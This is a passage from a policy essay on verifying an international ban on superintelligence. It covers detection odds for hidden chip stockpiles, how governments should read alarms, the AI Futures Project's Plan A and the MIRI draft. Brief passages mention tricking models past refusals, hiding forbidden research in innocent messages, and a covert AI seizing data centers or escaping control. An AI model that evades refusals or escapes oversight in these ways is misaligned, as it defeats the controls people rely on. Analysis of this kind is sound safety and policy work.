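| 3 years | 20% | 66% | 91% |
| 10 years | 52% | 97% | Over 99% |

Even the best of these detection systems would usually miss a project that lasted four months, but a large project would have to start hiding chips years before its training run.

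Governments also need time to respond. If they took a year to agree on what to do, they would have to discover a three-year project within two years to stop it before it finished. With a 30% chance of discovery each year, they would have a 51% chance of doing so, compared with 66% if they could act at once. A year is plausible, since Britain and the United States took more than six months to protest formally about Biopreparat after Pasechnik defected.

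### What silence and alarms would mean

Inspectors will usually have found nothing, and governments will have to decide how reassuring that is. Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. Its detection system raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where there is a covert project, and wrongly in 5% of the cases where there is none. (These numbers are invented too.)

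In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be cheating in 200 and honest in 800. The system would raise 160 correct alarms and miss 40 covert projects. It would also raise 40 false alarms and correctly raise no alarm in the other 760 cases. So the chance that the rival is cheating would be 80% after an alarm (160 of 200 alarms) and 5% without one (40 of 800 cases with no alarm).

The general formula for an alarm is

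chance of cheating after an alarm = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f],

where p is the chance of cheating beforehand, d is the chance of detecting a real project and f is the chance of a false alarm. The next table applies the same detection system to governments that start with different suspicions.

| Chance of cheating beforehand | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 94% |
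| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 25% |

If cheating is rare, three out of four alarms are false even with a fairly accurate system, because it wrongly flags 5% of honest cases and these outnumber the real projects. False alarms would also accumulate. An honest country with a 5% chance of being wrongly accused each year would have a 40% chance of at least one false accusation in ten years.

The table also shows how two governments could reason soundly from the same evidence and still disagree. After an alarm, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 50% would be almost certain of it, while one that had put it at 2% would think the accusation was probably wrong. An inspectorate could reduce the disagreement by publishing how often its methods had produced false alarms in tests, but it couldn't tell governments how much to distrust each other beforehand.

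Finding no sign of a secret project is much less informative if the detection system is weak. If the chance of detection were 30% instead of 80%, a government that initially put the probability of a secret project at 20% would still put it at about 16% after finding nothing. The estimate never reaches zero, however long nothing is found, so even an honest state could not meet a treaty requirement to prove it had no secret project.

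In practice, governments have to choose a level of doubt they can live with, and fear of superintelligence could make that level very low. A leader who simply compares expected harms should act when

chance of cheating ÷ chance of honesty > harm from wrongly acting ÷ harm from wrongly waiting.

A leader who thinks ignoring a real project would be nine times as bad as wrongly abandoning the agreement should therefore abandon it once the chance of cheating passes 10%. In the 2% case, a single alarm would be enough, although it would be false three times out of four. If the leader thinks ignoring a real project would be twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to just under 5%. A government that began with a 20% estimate would then abandon the agreement even if there were no alarm.

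It can be sensible to prepare for the possibility that missing chips are all in one secret data center, but this worst-case thinking is dangerous. The more catastrophic people believe superintelligence would be, the smaller the chance of a secret project they can tolerate before abandoning the agreement, and that belief is also the main reason to want a ban. Counting the full harm of abandoning the agreement by mistake would reduce this danger. If doing so would restart the race to superintelligence, it might be almost as dangerous as the secret project, and the tolerable chance would rise towards 50%.

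Adding a second check can help more than improving the first. Suppose inspectors visit the suspected site after every alarm, and that a visit confirms 90% of real projects and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent sites. In the 2% case, a visit that confirmed a project would raise the chance of cheating from 25% to about 85%, and one that didn't would lower it to about 3%. The visit has to provide evidence independent of the alarm, unlike the reports on Iraq that reinforced one another's mistakes.

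### The AI Futures Project's analysis

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends very badly. On 9 July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, which proposes avoiding that outcome through a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends the deal and does not forecast what governments will do, but it tries to predict what would happen if they adopted it.

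In Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into licensed data centers that each side can audit. After a temporary shutdown, companies may resume training more capable AI, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, AI matches the best human experts and development pauses again. Superintelligence follows in 2040, about ten years later than Plan A forecasts without a deal.

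In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes how the United States and China would search for chips. They would look for very large data centers and trace other chips through customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Even if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the group's calculations.

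In the scenario itself, China's hidden project has much less than 1.5% of the world's compute. In the branch where China cheats, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so its share is about 0.25%. The 1.5% and 0.25% figures are easier to reconcile with the estimates in the plan's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes under *Additional Research for Plan A*.

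The supplement assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently enforces the plan. The modellers estimate that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% range, so they see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Their median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

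| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the 80% range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips not located, according to Alexander | 3 million | 1.5% |

Alexander's 1.5% is therefore close to the most that the modellers expect China could hide, and the scenario describes a smaller project than their median. One of the modellers added that the median does not yet account for detection, which may explain part of the difference. The conversions in the table are approximate because the world's stock of chips would keep growing during 2029.

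"Unambiguous evidence" is a high standard. The United States might strongly suspect that a million chips were missing without being able to prove it. So even if the estimate is right, there could be a long dispute like the one over Iraq's unaccounted-for materials. The estimate also covers only Chinese cheating, although the United States would have more chips to hide.

### Why the hidden project would take so long

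The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow mainly because it would have so little compute. A member of the team wrote under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The group's best guess in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is that with a tenth of the research compute, the final acceleration towards superintelligence would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

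These figures allow a rough check on the claim of more than a decade. If every tenfold cut in compute slows progress by the same factor, a thirtyfold cut slows it by

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 6^1.48 ≈ 14 times.

One reader of the plan noticed that the deal comes about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. A secret project would take about 14 years to do that year of full-speed work, so one that started in 2030 would finish in 2044. The same reader also got 2044 from the scenario's account of the Chinese project. The group uses a more detailed model, but this simple calculation shows that the model's answer does not come from a hidden assumption that cheats are incompetent.

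But the 14-year estimate is very uncertain. The ends of Larsen's range give 6 and 22 years, and the number of chips also matters. If the thirtyfold shortage describes the project with 500,000 chips, one with the median 1.5 million would have only a tenfold shortage and would need about 6 years. It would then reach superintelligence in 2036, four years before the plan's legal developers.

Overall, the group estimates that a covert project has about a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected, before 2040. This figure combines the chance that the project is fast enough with the chance that it stays hidden, and the 10% alone doesn't show how likely each one is. If the project had a 40% chance of being fast enough and a 25% chance of staying hidden, the result would be 10%, and inspectors would be the main obstacle. A 12.5% chance of being fast enough and an 80%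 chance of staying hidden would also give 10%, but inspectors would hardly matter because the project would probably be too slow anyway.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of the modellers said that by 2040, lie detectors and ways of auditing AI without exposing its owner's secrets would make inspectors very confident that no covert project existed. Without those tools, the modeller still thought a project this size would very likely be discovered, but was less sure. Reliable lie detectors do not exist yet, and a member of the group put the chance of getting them in the scenario at about two in three.

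Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about their estimates, and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. Most of the uncertainty about how much a compute shortage slows a project comes from not knowing how fast AI methods are improving today.

### Better methods and falling thresholds

Scher and colleagues assume that better methods have recently cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold a year. At that rate, a project with a thirtyfold shortage of compute could match the leading laboratories' pre-deal capabilities in about three years. It would need more than eight years if the improvement were 1.5-fold a year, and almost 19 if it were 1.2-fold.

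These times apply to improvements that reach the project from outside. The group's slowdown estimate should already include most of what the project would discover itself. A hidden team with few chips could not keep up the recent pace of improvement alone, because leading companies achieved it with thousands of researchers and enormous amounts of compute for experiments.

Plan A requires companies to publish all their AI research, so a covert project could use improvements made elsewhere. To limit this, Plan A would make legal progress come mostly from using more chips, which a covert project can't get from reading a paper. Plan A also expects companies to spend less on research if competitors can use the results at once. But according to another participant in the discussion, Dean has accepted that publication alone would not slow the improvement of methods enough, and that regulation would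 have to provide most of the slowdown.

A critic in the same discussion expects such regulation to work badly. The critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. American officials are busy with other complaints, foreign companies copy the technique, and by the time anyone measures a danger, nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The critic doubts that governments could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. If half the recent pace means improvement by a factor of √3 each year, better methods would make up for a thirtyfold shortage in about six years.

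A sudden breakthrough would be worse than steady progress. One reader pointed out that 1.5 million H100s can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP a second, and that by one estimate a human brain needs about one petaFLOP a second. Such estimates differ enormously, but if this one is roughly right, a hidden project with that many chips would already have the hardware for a million brain-sized minds and would lack only the method. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that large breakthroughs that work with little compute have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain's methods without success. This is reasonable evidence that a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but weaker evidence that none would happen during an agreement meant to last for decades.

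Steady progress would eventually make the search for hidden sites ineffective too. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous training run would take, but suppose it takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, about what a frontier run might use in late 2026. The table shows how long it would be before clusters of different sizes could finish such a run in 100 days.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
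|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 2-fold | 7 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| 1.5-fold | 12 years | 18 years | 24 years |
| 1.2-fold | 27 years | 40 years | 53 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can usually recognise when nobody is hiding it. If progress continued at its recent pace, those enforcing a ban could therefore rely on satellites to find dangerous sites for about five years. More efficient chips would shorten that period. If a ban on research slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, satellite searches would stay useful for a generation.

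Governments could lower the compute threshold as training methods improved. But if the methods' efficiency tripled each year, the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to stay equally strict, and a cluster that can legally go unregistered can do that much computation in about a week. After a few more years of such reductions, the ban would cover ordinary office computers.

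Alexander expects that within a few decades people will be able to train dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department. He thinks agreements between countries that don't trust each other will then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification similarly warns that more efficient algorithms and distributed training make it hard to protect indirect monitoring against a determined cheat. It recommends developing secure chips that could report on their own use. These would help monitor registered chips but not old ones that someone had already hidden.

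### Stealing a finished model

A covert project could steal a frontier model instead of training one. Once it had copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it would need chips only to run or improve the model. This is a particular problem for Plan A, in which legal data centers hold AI as capable as the best human experts for several years. A hidden project with a copy could use it to do AI research.

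A stolen model could save a secret project a lot of time. If it saved three-quarters of the remaining work, a 14-year project would take three and a half years. Assuming, purely for illustration, a 30% chance of discovery each year, the chance of finding the project before it finished would fall from over 99% to about 71%.

The plan is to prevent theft by keeping the models in heavily guarded buildings. According to Alexander, the network connections would be so slow that copying a model through them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Larsen lists how to prevent theft as an open question. In the scenario, the two countries quickly become confident that their security works, and only then allow training to resume. They could wait if they were not confident, but the plan depends on their eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

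Distillation is a slower kind of copying, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This requires asking the better model many questions, but not entering the data center. Plan A would monitor how people use AI models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. A critic of the plan replied that users can often trick models into answering anyway, and that a cheat might hide forbidden research inside innocent-looking messages. Larsen wants better ways to put a limit on how much a project could gain from distillation. Until someone finds one, the 10% estimate could be too low even if every chip count is right.

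A complete halt would reduce this risk because there would be no newer models to steal. Models that existed when the halt began would still be dangerous if a covert project obtained them and tried to improve them, particularly if they could already do much of the research. One of Plan A's authors says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI can automate the programming in AI research. The scenario's deal starts about a year before that, and starting earlier would be safer. AI already writes so much of the laboratories' code that there may not be much time left to start early.

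### When the legal frontier stands still

The same secret project would have very different prospects under Plan A and the MIRI draft. In Plan A, legal developers keep improving their models with far more chips than the project has, so even if it makes steady progress, it is probably building something that other countries already have. Under the MIRI draft's complete halt, the legal frontier stays where it was, so a project that keeps making progress will eventually pass it.

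Suppose a covert project starts with one-thirtieth of the frontier's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. The project doubles its effective compute every year, so after five years it has 32 times what it started with, slightly more than the frontier had at the start. If a halt has kept legal developers at that level, the project now has the most capable AI in the world. If they had instead tripled their effective compute every year, they would be more than 200 times ahead of it.

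One of Plan A's authors sees hidden projects as a reason against a halt, even one in which governments dismantle chip factories. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over other countries. Under a halt, the same project might improve its methods 10- or 100-fold during the 2030s while negotiations dragged on, and by 2040 it might be a few years from automating AI research. But the author says it isn't obvious which way this would go.

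The critic who doubted that governments could regulate methods thinks a halt would be safer. If the world had few chips and little advanced robotics, a secretly built AI would need factories and power stations before it could threaten anyone, and other countries would notice them. In Plan A, the AI might instead take over some of the huge legal data centers and robot factories. This argument is strong if superintelligence needs a visible industry to become dangerous, but much weaker if it could do serious damage through hacking or persuasion.

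Time may also work against the hidden project under a halt. The critic understands that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half of them failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, 500,000 chips would shrink to 125,000 in ten years. Another participant suggests the supply of hidden chips could also fall because new leaders might change course, staff might leak, and owners might sell chips to a government buy-back scheme. For a halt to become safer over time, these losses would have to outpace improvements in methods. Losing three-quarters of the chips over ten years would offset improvements of only about 15% a year, far below the recent pace of threefold a year.

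A halt would also leave governments unsure how far a hidden project could have got, because nobody would be doing the same research legally. To find out, governments could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they thought a cheat might have, but if it succeeded, they would have built the system they had agreed not to build.

Plan A avoids some of these problems but is more dangerous if the agreement collapses. By then the world would have many more chips, which governments could quickly use to race for superintelligence. Larsen reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder". The modellers put the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040 at about 50%, five times their estimate of the chance that a covert project succeeds. Past arms control agreements give some support for this pessimism. Alexander notes that the nuclear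 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades and then lapsed in 2026.

If the 10% and 50% are roughly right, designers of an agreement should worry more about keeping governments in it than about finding the last hidden chips. The two risks are connected, because a credible accusation of cheating or a false alarm could break the agreement.

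### How confident should anyone be?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. They could be right even if a few clusters went undiscovered, as long as none could get far enough to build superintelligence.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes a similarly optimistic view, arguing that inspectors working alongside staff at laboratories and data centers could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. It compares such a run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. That seems fair for a declared data center, but less so for an undeclared one that inspectors don't know exists.

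The critic who prefers a halt puts the chance that spies would discover an undeclared project at over 70%. This assumes that governments had taken the danger seriously enough to dismantle the chip industry, and that they would probably bomb any project they found. The critic doesn't say what period the estimate covers. A 70% chance over ten years would mean about 11% a year, not far above the historical rate of discovery for secret weapons programmes. Over three years it would mean 33% a year, which would need much better intelligence than in most past cases.

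These are all informed judgments, and none comes from a test. Governments could get better evidence before signing anything by hiding some of their own chips and seeing whether a separate team finds them, much as banks and airports test their security. Even a few dozen trials would give a rough detection rate for sites of different sizes, and a false alarm rate.

Such trials would not measure how likely anyone was to cheat, and people who have studied Plan A disagree about that as well. The critic thinks that if the United States and China were frightened enough to sign a serious agreement, neither would want a secret project. Another participant replied that each country could still gain power by building AI slightly more capable than the agreement allowed, and that if both were very afraid, they would set a lower limit and then be tempted to break it. The critic answered that countries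 sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme, which suggests that a government might also cheat on an AI ban. But Soviet leaders did not believe that their biological weapons might escape their control and kill everyone in Moscow. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence might escape their control and kill their own people, cheating might be rare. Most alarms about secret projects would then be false, and the greatest danger to the governments might be how they responded to those alarms.
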